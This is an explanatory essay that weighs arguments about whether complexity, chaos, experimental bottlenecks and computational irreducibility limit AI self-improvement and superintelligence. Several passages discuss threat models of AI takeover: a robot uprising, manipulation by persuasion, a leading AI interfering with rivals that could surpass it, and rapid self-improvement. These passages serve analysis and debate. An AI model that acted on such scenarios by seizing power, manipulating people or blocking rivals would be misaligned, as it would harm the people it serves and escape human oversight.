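Epoch's index works similarly. Under its formula, each additional point of capability multiplies the ratio of a model's expected score to its missed score on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. With the slopes given earlier, a gain of 14 points multiplies this ratio by about 3 on WeirdML and about 19 on ARC-AGI. Linear growth on the index therefore means exponential growth in these ratios.

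Kelly was right that "exponential growth in intelligence" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a unit, but his own claim that AI was clearly not improving exponentially has the same problem. A forecast about a particular use of AI can avoid this by using a unit that suits the use. An employer deciding which tasks to hand over learns more from minutes of skilled work than from index points, although a model that fails half the time will still need supervision.

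METR's measure has also become hard to use for the newest models, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could conclude only that the model reached at least 16 hours. The measure therefore can't yet show whether the doubling has continued at the same rate.

### Thinking and experiment

Kelly's fifth heresy is that intelligence is only one factor in progress. He calls the opposite belief, that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back, "thinkism". His main examples are curing cancer and extending life. He argues that no intelligence could work out how the body ages just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because some of the necessary data do not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's also could not learn anything new about subatomic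 particles without a collider. Collecting the data often takes calendar time too, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

Kelly argues that a superintelligence could not avoid experiments by simulating the cell. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, he says, and researchers then have to check it against the real thing, which runs at its own speed. He thinks a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body itself. He accepts that simulations can still help researchers choose the most promising experiments.

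This is a convincing argument against instant discoveries. Kelly agrees, however, that AI will greatly accelerate science, and his argument does not determine by how much. Suppose that a research project takes ten years, of which four go on thinking and six on waiting for experiments. If thinking took no time at all, the project would still take six years, so it would be only about 1.7 times as fast. In general, if a fraction *w* of the time goes on waiting, then:

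greatest possible speed-up from faster thinking = 1 ÷ *w*

Faster thinking can't even double the speed of a field that spends 60% of its time waiting for experiments, but it could make a field that spends only 10% of its time waiting up to ten times as fast. Mathematicians don't need lab experiments, and programmers can test much of their work in seconds, so thinkism, the belief that thinking can replace experiment, is a much smaller mistake in those fields than in medicine.

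The formula assumes that smarter researchers would run the same experiments in the same order. If the six years of waiting consisted of six one-year experiments, and a better choice of experiments made three of them unnecessary, instant thinking would reduce the project to three years. Researchers can also run some experiments at the same time, or learn more from the results they have. For example, AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and it can now predict many others without a new experiment for each one. Kelly is right that the original data had to come from laboratories, but better analysis of that data replaced a great deal of later laboratory work.

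Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepted most of Kelly's premises in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce, as an economist might ask how much another worker adds to a farm with little land. He names five limits on its value: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the unpredictability of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Intelligence can get around some of these limits over time, for instance through faster experimental methods. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

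The speedup Amodei predicts would make research about ten times as fast, which is far from instant but would still transform medicine. His figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, and he leads a company that sells AI. But his essay shows that someone can reject thinkism and still expect machine intelligence to have enormous effects.

There is little experimental evidence on how much AI advice helps in a laboratory. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 language models. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant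 either.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Kelly applies the same argument to AI research. He sees no evidence that a machine could create a smarter one just by thinking about intelligence, because inventing new kinds of minds also takes data, experiments, and trial and error. AI researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but their largest experiments run on expensive computers for weeks or months.

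One can apply Bostrom's formula, effort divided by difficulty, to Kurzweil's levels. If each level requires *c* times as much research as the one before, and reaching a level makes AI researchers *m* times as productive, then each level takes *c* ÷ *m* times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first level takes a year and that *c* is 2.

| Gain in productivity per level | Years for the first level | Second | Third | Fourth |
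|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.37 |
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 times | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

In the first row, machines contribute more and more to research, but progress still slows. In the last row, progress accelerates, and any number of levels would fit into five years if there were no other limits. Eventually something else would limit progress, such as a shortage of chips or the time needed to train a model. Kurzweil's claim that each level takes exponentially more effort is therefore compatible with an explosion if productivity rises faster than the effort required.

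AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to begin improving itself in this way within two to ten years. It argues that the resulting models will be so capable that present claims about what AI cannot do will become irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. In a guide to their essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI could not overcome them by improving its own design. Both sides could be partly right. An AI might redesign itself quickly and still have to wait years for the results of a drug trial, but it might also loosen that limit by thinking of a better trial.

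Evidence from 2026 shows that AI does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models led 26% of the company's own AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work and the ratings were made by Anthropic's own models. Kirgis and colleagues reported less favourable results from an outside test in July. AI agents did all the engineering needed to investigate two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected the results in both cases. Neither study estimates whether *m* is larger than *c*. Even if AI did most of a company's research, each advance could still take longer than the last.

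## Whether hard problems cap what a smarter machine can do

Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives a reason to expect each advance in AI to take longer than the last. For many useful problems, every known method needs time or memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. On such problems, a machine far faster than any person could solve only slightly larger cases than people can, and might gain little from doing so.

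The science fiction writer Ramez Naam made this argument in early 2014 in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, using chemistry as his main example. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, yet chemists still cannot solve the exact equations for anything with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods, which are also the least accurate, take four times as long for a system twice the size.

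Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, similarly claimed that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen quotes him in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig are more cautious in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They suggest that designing an ultraintelligent machine might itself be an exponentially hard problem, which even exponential progress in technology would not solve without shortcuts.

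### P, NP and the worst case

Complexity theorists classify problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. A problem is in P if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>. Sorting a list, for example, is in P.

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, whether or not it can find one quickly. Suppose a salesman wants to visit 20 cities and return home within 3,000 kilometres. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up 20 distances. Finding one by trying every route would take far longer, because there are about 60 million billion of them.

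Every problem in P is also in NP. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P, so that finding a solution is sometimes much harder than checking it, but nobody has proved this. A method that always solved the salesman's problem quickly would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Theorists call problems at least this hard NP-hard.

These classes describe worst-case complexity, which is how the resources needed to solve a problem's hardest instances grow with input size. A problem can be NP-hard even if most of the instances people encounter are easy.

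### How little extra speed can buy

Suppose a computer has to find the one correct setting of *n* on-off switches by trying all 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities. At a billion settings a second, it can get through 50 switches in 13 days. In about the same time, a computer a million times faster could manage only 70. Each extra switch doubles the work, and twenty doublings multiply it by 1,048,576. In general:

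extra switches = log<sub>2</sub>(speed-up)

A speed-up helps much more if the work grows more slowly with problem size. The table shows how large a problem a computer could handle after a million-fold speed-up if its previous limit was size 50.

| How the work grows | New size |
|---|---|
| *n* | 50 million |
| *n*<sup>2</sup> | 50,000 |
| *n*<sup>3</sup> | 5,000 |
| 2<sup>*n*</sup> | 70 |

A smarter machine might also find a better method. If each extra switch added 10% to the work instead of doubling it, the original computer could handle about 360 switches in 13 days. NP-hard problems could have methods like this even if P and NP differ, because the work would still grow exponentially. The switch example therefore shows the limits of extra speed much more clearly than the limits of extra intelligence.

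### Chaos and long-term plans

Better measurements can bring equally small returns in forecasting. A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day until the forecast is useless. Halving the initial error then makes the forecast useful for one more day. Measurements a thousand times more accurate add about ten days, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, and measurements a million times more accurate add about twenty.

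In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) note that beyond about ten days, weather simulations predict less accurately than local climate records. Better instruments cannot extend this limit indefinitely, because quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms and chaos can amplify it. Some forecasts are therefore impossible for any intelligence.

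In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, applied this idea to a conflict between people and machines. They expect AI to surpass people in fields such as software engineering and hacking. But people would have AI tools as well, so the relevant contest is between people with those tools and an AI that makes its own long-term plans. The tools would do short-term work that people can judge before acting on it, such as designing a bridge. Nobody can judge a ten-year business strategy with confidence until someone has tried it. Barak and Edelman argue that the best forecaster barely beats a simple rule of thumb over such long periods, so AI could be a far better engineer than any person without being a much better chief executive.

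Barak and Edelman support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who became doctors had scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees and 0.6 for mayors. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

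This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because it covers only the narrow range of human ability. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that firms may also trade some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma. Among the chief executives, average scores rose with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. This may be because larger firms attract cleverer applicants, but the pattern does not suggest that intelligence matters less as decisions become more complicated.

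AI Impacts agrees that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and greater intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

AI Impacts' example of a chaotic game is pinball, in which nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so measuring the position a thousand times more precisely lets a player predict only about four more bounces. Yet some people are extremely good at pinball. They avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming for ramps that bring it back. In the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a commenter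 quotes Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

Players can do this because they keep correcting the ball's course. If errors double every day, someone who must commit to a plan 30 days ahead needs measurements about a billion times finer than the error the plan can tolerate. Someone who can measure and adjust every day needs measurements only twice as fine as that error, provided the adjustments are strong enough. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore much more convincing for decisions that are hard to revise, such as where to build a factory, than for a plan that an AI could change every hour.

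### Gwern's replies

According to the complexity objection, as Gwern sets it out, most useful tasks are NP-hard or worse, and anyone can solve only small instances of them. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, which brings it slightly larger rewards that have little effect in the long run. Gwern thinks each of these claims is doubtful or false.

The claim about useful tasks relies on worst cases, which may be rare in practice. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, although checking every route is impractical even for a few dozen. People also rarely need a perfect answer. By 2007 a program had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Another example is protein folding, which Naam listed among the problems that remained hard despite decades of faster computers.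 AlphaFold now predicts many protein shapes without solving the exact equations.

Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, such as how long each step takes, so one machine can run a million times faster than another even if difficulty grows at the same rate for both. This is a strong reply to the objection if the work grows as *n*<sup>2</sup>, since the faster machine can then handle problems a thousand times larger in the same time. The reply is weak if the work doubles with each extra switch, because the same speedup then allows only about 20 more switches.

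Complexity theory is a decent guide to which problems are hard, a commenter on Gwern's essay *Complexity no bar to AI* points out, especially if one asks how long it takes to find an approximate answer in an average case. For example, sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on LessWrong, therefore goes too far in saying that the theory tells us nothing practical about the limits of AI or human abilities.

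Gwern's reply about rewards matters most for AI risk, because a small advantage can decide a contest. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, while Komodo, the leading engine in 2016, was rated 3358. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% against him. If every game ended in a win or a loss, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Much smaller advantages also add up, as the table shows.

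| Chance of winning one game | Best of 5 | Best of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 94% | 99.8% | More than 99.9% |

The table assumes that a loss in one game does not affect the next, and it applies only to contests. A delivery firm that shortens its routes by 0.04% saves 0.04% of the distance, however many routes it runs, though even a small saving might help it undercut a rival. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, makes the same distinction about a robot uprising. To defeat humanity, robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

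### Chess and mathematics as tests

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess, generalized to boards of any size, is EXPTIME-complete. This means that the time needed to work out perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board in the worst case, whether or not P equals NP. Machines have nevertheless been better at chess than the best human since 1997.

The theorem describes how difficulty grows with the size of the board, so it does not apply directly to the ordinary board with 64 squares. But nobody has worked out perfect play for that board either. Engines win without it, and their play has shown how far human players were from the limit. Gwern quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote in 2013 that top grandmasters, except at their very best, were lucky to choose the engine Rybka's preferred move 55% of the time. Myhrvold himself mentioned chess and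 Go as games that computers had mastered. As Gwern points out, these examples count against inferring from a problem's complexity that machines will not surpass people at it.

Mathematics is a better test of what Myhrvold predicted. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult, research-level problems, in July 2025, the best AI scored about 5%. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected many of the problems between them and cut their number from 50 to 43. The problems also have known answers, so the test does not measure how well AI does on questions nobody has answered.

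OpenAI's newest results do concern such questions. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company says that results without such proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Outside mathematicians have had almost no time to check those results. Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem the manuscript describes.

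With Lean, a simple program can verify a proof that a far more capable system took a long time to find, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Even if every manuscript is correct, machines will still be unable to solve many mathematical problems, and we can't tell from the manuscripts how many problems the model failed to solve. But correct manuscripts would show that a machine can make original progress in a subject whose hardest problems no computer can solve.

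### Wolfram's survey of small programs

Theorists can rarely prove that the fastest known method for solving a problem is the fastest possible. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (January 2026), Wolfram approached the question by testing every program below a certain size. His programs were Turing machines, idealised computers that move along a tape of 0s and 1s and change the digits according to a table of rules. A machine with more states has a longer table. Wolfram ran all 4,096 machines with two states and nearly three million with three on whole-number inputs, and recorded their outputs and the number of steps they took. If only one machine of a given size computes a function, no machine of that size can compute it faster.

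For every function that the two-state machines could compute for all inputs, the fastest machine's worst-case time grew no faster than the square of the input's length. With three states, some functions took exponential time even on the fastest machine. One of these functions was very simple, since the difference between its output and input repeated in a cycle of 16. Among the more than four billion machines with four states, Wolfram found one that computes the same function in at most seven steps for long inputs. But for the slowest function he found among the three-state machines, no four-state machine was significantly faster.

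A slightly larger program can make an exponentially slow computation almost instant, or it can make hardly any difference, and one cannot tell which from how simple the function is. Both sides of the dispute about AI can cite this. Wolfram regards the functions that larger programs barely speed up as examples of computational irreducibility, and he expects them to become more common as machines get larger, but he has not proved it. His exact results apply only to programs far smaller than any useful software, and he does not claim to have settled whether P equals NP.

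The survey also supports Gwern's point about worst cases. For one fairly typical two-state machine, the slowest 11-digit input took 43 steps, but the median was 13. Almost all the machines Wolfram examined had many quick runs and a few slow ones.

### What the objection does limit

Complexity is a serious barrier when only an exact answer will do and someone has deliberately chosen a hard problem. Encryption is the clearest example. A common type of cipher uses a key of 128 binary digits, which gives 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys. If an attacker's computers become a million times faster, a defender can cancel the gain by adding 20 digits to the key. A superintelligence would probably be unable to read a well-encrypted message by trying keys, though it might find a weakness in the cipher or avoid the cipher altogether. Gwern notes that the United States' National Security Agency has intercepted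 computers in the post to plant bugs in them, exploited software errors and obtained keys by theft or subpoena.

Chaos similarly rules out some imagined routes to an AI takeover, but not others. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI's remark slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. No intelligence could predict such a chain. AI Impacts also argues that an AI could not manipulate people by simulating their brains in detail, because chaotic activity in the neurons would make the simulation wrong within about a second. But persuasion does not require such a simulation. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI outperformed elite debaters largely by writing faster.

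The objection also casts doubt on unlimited self-improvement. Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. His figures follow if a mind of intelligence *I* takes *I*<sup>2</sup> units of research to design, and researchers work at a rate proportional to their intelligence. A human team with intelligence 1 does 4 units of research and builds an AI with intelligence 2. In the same time, that AI does 8 units and builds one with intelligence √8, or 2.83, about 40% better. The next improvement is only 19%. Progress levels off at 4, because an AI at that level does 16 units of research, just enough to design its equal.

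This version assumes that every AI starts its research from scratch. The results are different if each one adds to the research already done.

| AI | Intelligence if each starts from scratch | Intelligence if each builds on earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Third | 3.36 | 5.09 |
| Fourth | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| Eventual limit | 4 | None |

In the last column, intelligence rises by a little under 2 each time, with no explosion but also no ceiling. Gwern makes the related criticism that Naam holds computing power fixed. Even if every AI starts from scratch, doubling the computing power doubles the limit from 4 to 8.

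According to another post on the Princeton CITP blog, where Felten published his reply to Kelly, designing machines might be like chess, where exponential increases in computing power bring only steady gains in skill. If so, a self-improving machine's intelligence would grow over time *T* roughly as *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than a straight line. Nobody knows whether designing machines is like this, as the post acknowledges. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, a reply to Naam, Hertling (2014) compares the whole question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows accurately.

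Naam also points to Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, some of which then help to design the next ones. This helped computing power double at a roughly constant rate for decades, which is exponential growth but not a sudden explosion. Intel depended on factories, suppliers and customers, and an AI that needed better hardware to improve itself would depend on them too. Barak and Edelman expect a self-improving AI to meet hard limits if it can only rewrite its own software, because the performance of current systems depends heavily on the amount of data and computing power used to train them.

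## Wolfram's argument that no AI can be best at everything

Wolfram argues that a self-improving AI can never become the best program, because some other program will always surpass it. Shortages of data, chips or electricity might also hold the AI back, but his objection would apply even without them. He derives it from computational irreducibility, which is easiest to see in a program small enough to work through by hand.

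### Rule 30 by hand

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1, together with a rule for working out the next row. In rule 30, one of Wolfram's standard examples, a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, writes the rule as:

new value = left XOR (centre OR right)

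OR gives 1 if at least one of the two values is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. So if either the cell or its right-hand neighbour is 1, the new value is the opposite of the left-hand neighbour's. If both are 0, it is the same as the left-hand neighbour's.

The table starts from a single 1 with nothing but 0s on either side.

| Step | Row | Centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 |
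| 2 | 1 1 0 0 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 |

At step 2, for example, the centre cell becomes 0 because it and its left-hand neighbour were both 1 at step 1. The centre column continues 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, with no obvious pattern. Wolfram (2019) notes in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that running the rule as far as the *n*th centre cell takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> cell updates. The thousandth therefore takes about a million updates.

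Some rules have a shortcut. In rule 90, a cell's new value is its left neighbour XOR its right neighbour. Starting from a single 1, every row is symmetrical, so the centre cell's two neighbours always match and XOR always gives 0. We therefore know that the millionth centre cell is 0 without running the rule. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the centre column of rule 30. If none exists, the column is computationally irreducible.

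Other parts of the rule 30 pattern are easy to predict. From step 2 onwards, every row begins 1, 1, 0, and the fourth cell is 0 at even steps and 1 at odd steps. Each row starts one place further left than the last, so the new fourth cell sits below the old third cell, which is 0, and the cell to the left of that is 1. The rule then makes the new fourth cell the opposite of the old one. The fourth cell at step one million must therefore be 0. Wolfram calls such a predictable feature a pocket of reducibility. He holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many pockets, although this does not guarantee that any of them answers a question people care about.

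### What is proved and what is conjecture

In 2019, Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column of rule 30: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether 0 and 1 appear equally often on average, and whether finding the *n*th cell takes at least on the order of *n* steps. All three are still open. Condrey proves in a September 2026 preprint that if a pattern starts with a finite, nonzero number of 1s, none of its columns settles permanently on 0 or on 1. The proof does not rule out a longer repeating cycle.

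*Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) describes the pattern's diagonals with formulas that are quick to evaluate once worked out. But each centre cell lies on a different diagonal, and the formulas grow rapidly, from a measured size of 105 for diagonal 20 to 64,939 for diagonal 44. The paper does not prove that the centre column has no shortcut. Even a proof that the thousandth cell needs a thousand steps would not rule out a method a thousand times faster than running the rule.

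Wolfram's general argument relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the claim that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can do equally sophisticated computations, whether they are brains, computers, the weather or tiny programs. If so, he reasons, a brain or an AI cannot in general find a shortcut to predict what such a system will do, because the predictor is no more sophisticated than the system.

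The principle is a conjecture. Wolfram's *What Is Ruliology?* (2026) supports it partly with proofs that two very simple systems, a cellular automaton called rule 110 and a Turing machine with two states and three colours, are universal. This means that they can carry out any computation if they start in a suitable state. But proofs about particular programs can't establish a claim about nearly everything in nature. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* lists the universality of rule 30 itself as an unsolved problem.

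Irreducibility also does not follow from universality alone. A universal computer can run programs whose results are easy to predict, such as one that prints 0 forever. Two systems that can do the same computations can also do them at very different speeds. Even if the centre column of rule 30 is irreducible, a person doing one update a second would need almost twelve days without sleep to reach its thousandth cell, whereas a computer doing a billion updates a second would need a thousandth of a second.

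Wolfram set out these ideas in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. Critics have objected to them on several grounds. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues that irreducibility is "not absolute" and depends on the level of description. Nobody can track every air molecule in a room, but a simple law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of the air. Wolfram can accept this example as a pocket of reducibility. The disagreement is about how many of the things people want to predict are reducible in this way, which the principle does not determine.

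The Single Lunch blog post *Why Stephen Wolfram's research program is a dead end* (2020) criticizes Wolfram's research for being far from testable against real-world data. A reader of Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) suggested that he distinguish degrees of irreducibility, as complexity theorists distinguish classes of problem. The suggestion is useful because a process with no shortcut is very different from one with a shortcut that takes a lot of computation.

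### The argument against an apex intelligence

Wolfram (2023) applies irreducibility to AI risk in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, an essay published on 15 March 2023. He considers the possibility that AIs improve themselves until a single "apex intelligence" dominates everything else. He replies that irreducibility implies that no computational system can be best at everything. Whatever achievement someone specifies, a system "somewhere out there in the computational universe" will exceed it. He concludes that there will inevitably be an ecosystem of AIs with no single winner.

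He attributes the claim about achievements to metabiology, a field that models evolution with computer programs. Earlier in the essay he says that evolution likewise can never produce an ultimate winning organism because, by any measure of fitness, a better one is always possible.

Wolfram's example is the time a Turing machine runs before it halts. Whatever limit someone names, some machine will run longer and then halt. If the limit is a million steps, a machine with a million and one states can pass through each state once and then stop.

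The example works because machines can be arbitrarily large, just as there is no largest number. It does not depend on irreducibility. If the size is fixed, at least one of the machines that halt on a given input must run at least as long as all the others, as is true of the two-state machines in Wolfram's survey. At larger sizes it may be impossible to prove which machine runs longest, but one still does. Real AIs have limited chips, memory and electricity, so the halting example doesn't rule out a best AI among those that anyone could build.

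The argument also depends on achievements having no upper limit, so it does not apply to games such as noughts and crosses, which a program can already play perfectly.

Wolfram writes that the ecosystem may be the inevitable final outcome but that things could go differently in the shorter term, and he does not say it will arrive in time to protect people. He sees "a certain danger" in the current tendency to centralise AI, because it could make AI behaviour less stable than it would be with many AIs in equilibrium. He also worries that AIs may inherit from humans a drive to win, perhaps against humans themselves. He suggests that a constitution for AIs might help until they reach equilibrium, though he thinks nobody could foresee all its consequences or guarantee how the AIs would behave. Wolfram reissued the essay as an ebook in 2026, with the same section headings.

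Wolfram bases his confidence in the equilibrium on a comparison with nature, which he says gives one the feeling that nothing too dramatic will happen. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because many species can lose out even when none is best at everything. People and the animals they brought with them wiped out the dodo, for example.

### What a better program would not guarantee

Even if Wolfram is right that some possible program surpasses any given AI, it does not follow that humans surpass that AI. For example, someone may always be able to write a stronger chess engine than the current best one, at least until an engine plays perfectly, but both engines would beat Magnus Carlsen.

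Even if a better program is possible, someone also has to find it, build it and give it a computer to run on, and the leading AI might interfere with any of these steps. The better program might need more memory than anyone can afford, or even more than the Earth could supply. If someone did build it, it might be no friendlier to people than the AI it surpassed.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a similar argument to prove that every large language model must give false answers to some questions. The proof lists all possible models and all possible questions. It defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. The paper acknowledges that this assumes a standard of truth outside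 the list of models. The proof does not show that anyone would ask the questions a model gets wrong. It would apply equally to a person if a computer program could reproduce that person's answers.

A weaker version of Wolfram's argument is more persuasive. If irreducibility stops even the leading AI from foreseeing everything that rivals might invent, the AI can't be certain of keeping its lead forever. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of permanent rule by one machine. But we can't tell from this how long the lead might last, and Wolfram doesn't estimate it.

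### The tournament of small machines

Wolfram's *Games between Programs* (June 2026) reports an experiment in which programs compete with one another, making it possible to test what follows when none of them is unbeatable. In each round of the main game, match-or-not, both players choose one of two actions, here called heads and tails. Player 1 scores +1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ, and player 2 scores the opposite. A long-run average of +1 means that a player eventually wins every round.

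The players are finite state machines, each of which is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state determines what the machine plays and which state follows each possible choice by its opponent. A machine with one state can only repeat the same choice, while a machine with two can also alternate between heads and tails or copy its opponent's last choice.

An invented example shows why extra states help. Suppose player 1 may face any of four opponents: one that always plays heads, one that always plays tails, and two that alternate, starting with heads or with tails. A machine that copies its opponent's last choice will match the constant players from the second round on, but it will never match the alternating ones after the first round. The five-state machine below beats all four.

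| State | Plays | Next state if the opponent plays heads | Next state if the opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Heads | A | B |
| A | Heads | A | C |
| B | Tails | D | B |
| C | Heads | D | D |
| D | Tails | C | C |

It uses the opening rounds to identify its opponent. It stays in A or B against a constant player and moves between C and D against an alternating one. It loses at most two rounds and then wins the rest.

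Wolfram found 22 two-state machines that behave differently, and 956 such machines with three states. He tested every two-state machine against all the others, then searched for larger machines that did well against them. He found some of the larger machines through a simple form of evolution, making random changes to a machine and keeping the changes that did not lower its average score. The last column of the table converts each average into the share of rounds won, which is (1 + average) ÷ 2.

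| Machine | Opponents | Average score | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best two-state machine | Two-state machines | 0.151 | 58% |
| Best three-state machine | Two-state machines | 0.593 | 80% |
| Evolved four-state machine | Two-state machines | About 0.62 | 81% |
| Evolved ten-state machine | Two-state machines | 1 | 100% |
| The same ten-state machine | Three-state machines | 0.603 | 80% |

The ten-state machine works much like the invented one, settling into different groups of states depending on the opponent. It eventually wins every round against all 22 two-state machines, but not against all the three-state ones.

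In this game, every machine loses every round to some machine no larger than itself. Anyone who knows a machine's rules can work out what it will play next and which action beats it. The machine has no randomness, so if its opponent always plays the winning action, its route through its own states is fixed. A machine with ten states must return to one of them within ten rounds, after which the route repeats. The opponent therefore needs at most ten states to produce the winning sequence, and the same reasoning applies to machines of any size.

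Wolfram's claim that there can be no apex is therefore exactly true in this small world. The ten-state machine still beats every two-state machine, even though another machine could beat it just as thoroughly.

Wolfram does not apply the tournament to AI risk or compare its machines to people and superintelligence. He mentions competition between AIs only once, in a list of fields where the path from detailed behaviour to a simple model may differ. The tournament is too simple to support a forecast. Unlike people, its machines cannot learn, make alliances or change the rules. The ten-state machine evolved against a known list of opponents, and the tournament did not penalise extra states.

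The machines also cannot play at random. Anyone who chooses by tossing a fair coin in match-or-not will score about zero in the long run, however clever the opponent is. Random play offers no such protection in many real contests. For example, a chess player who chose every move by tossing coins would lose badly.

Extra size mattered much less in Wolfram's second game, the prisoner's dilemma, than in match-or-not. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. The best two-state machine averaged about −0.87 against the other two-state machines, while an evolved ten-state machine averaged −0.73, where higher is better. The same increase in size had raised the score in match-or-not from 0.151 to 1. How far a more capable player can pull ahead therefore depends on the game as well as the players.

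Wolfram concludes that one usually has to run a competition to see who wins. He also tried cellular automata as players. When he set rule 6 against rule 7, which both belong to a simpler family than rule 30, it was still unclear after 500 rounds which would win. This supports his conclusion. But although some contests are irreducible, others can have very predictable results, as the ten-state machine's record against the two-state ones shows.

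### Neural networks and irreducible systems

Wolfram had tested AI against irreducibility more directly in *Can AI Solve Science?*, published in March 2024. He trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. The network received the first half of a pattern and had to predict the rest. It usually succeeded where the pattern was simple, but it got the details wrong where the pattern was complicated, and small mistakes made later predictions worse.

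He found similar results with the three-body problem, which asks how three objects move under one another's gravity. His network did fairly well on simple paths and worse on complicated ones. AI predictions of protein shapes also matched experiments better for proteins with simple structures. He concluded that AI will help science but never completely solve it, because there will always be irreducible processes that nothing can shortcut.

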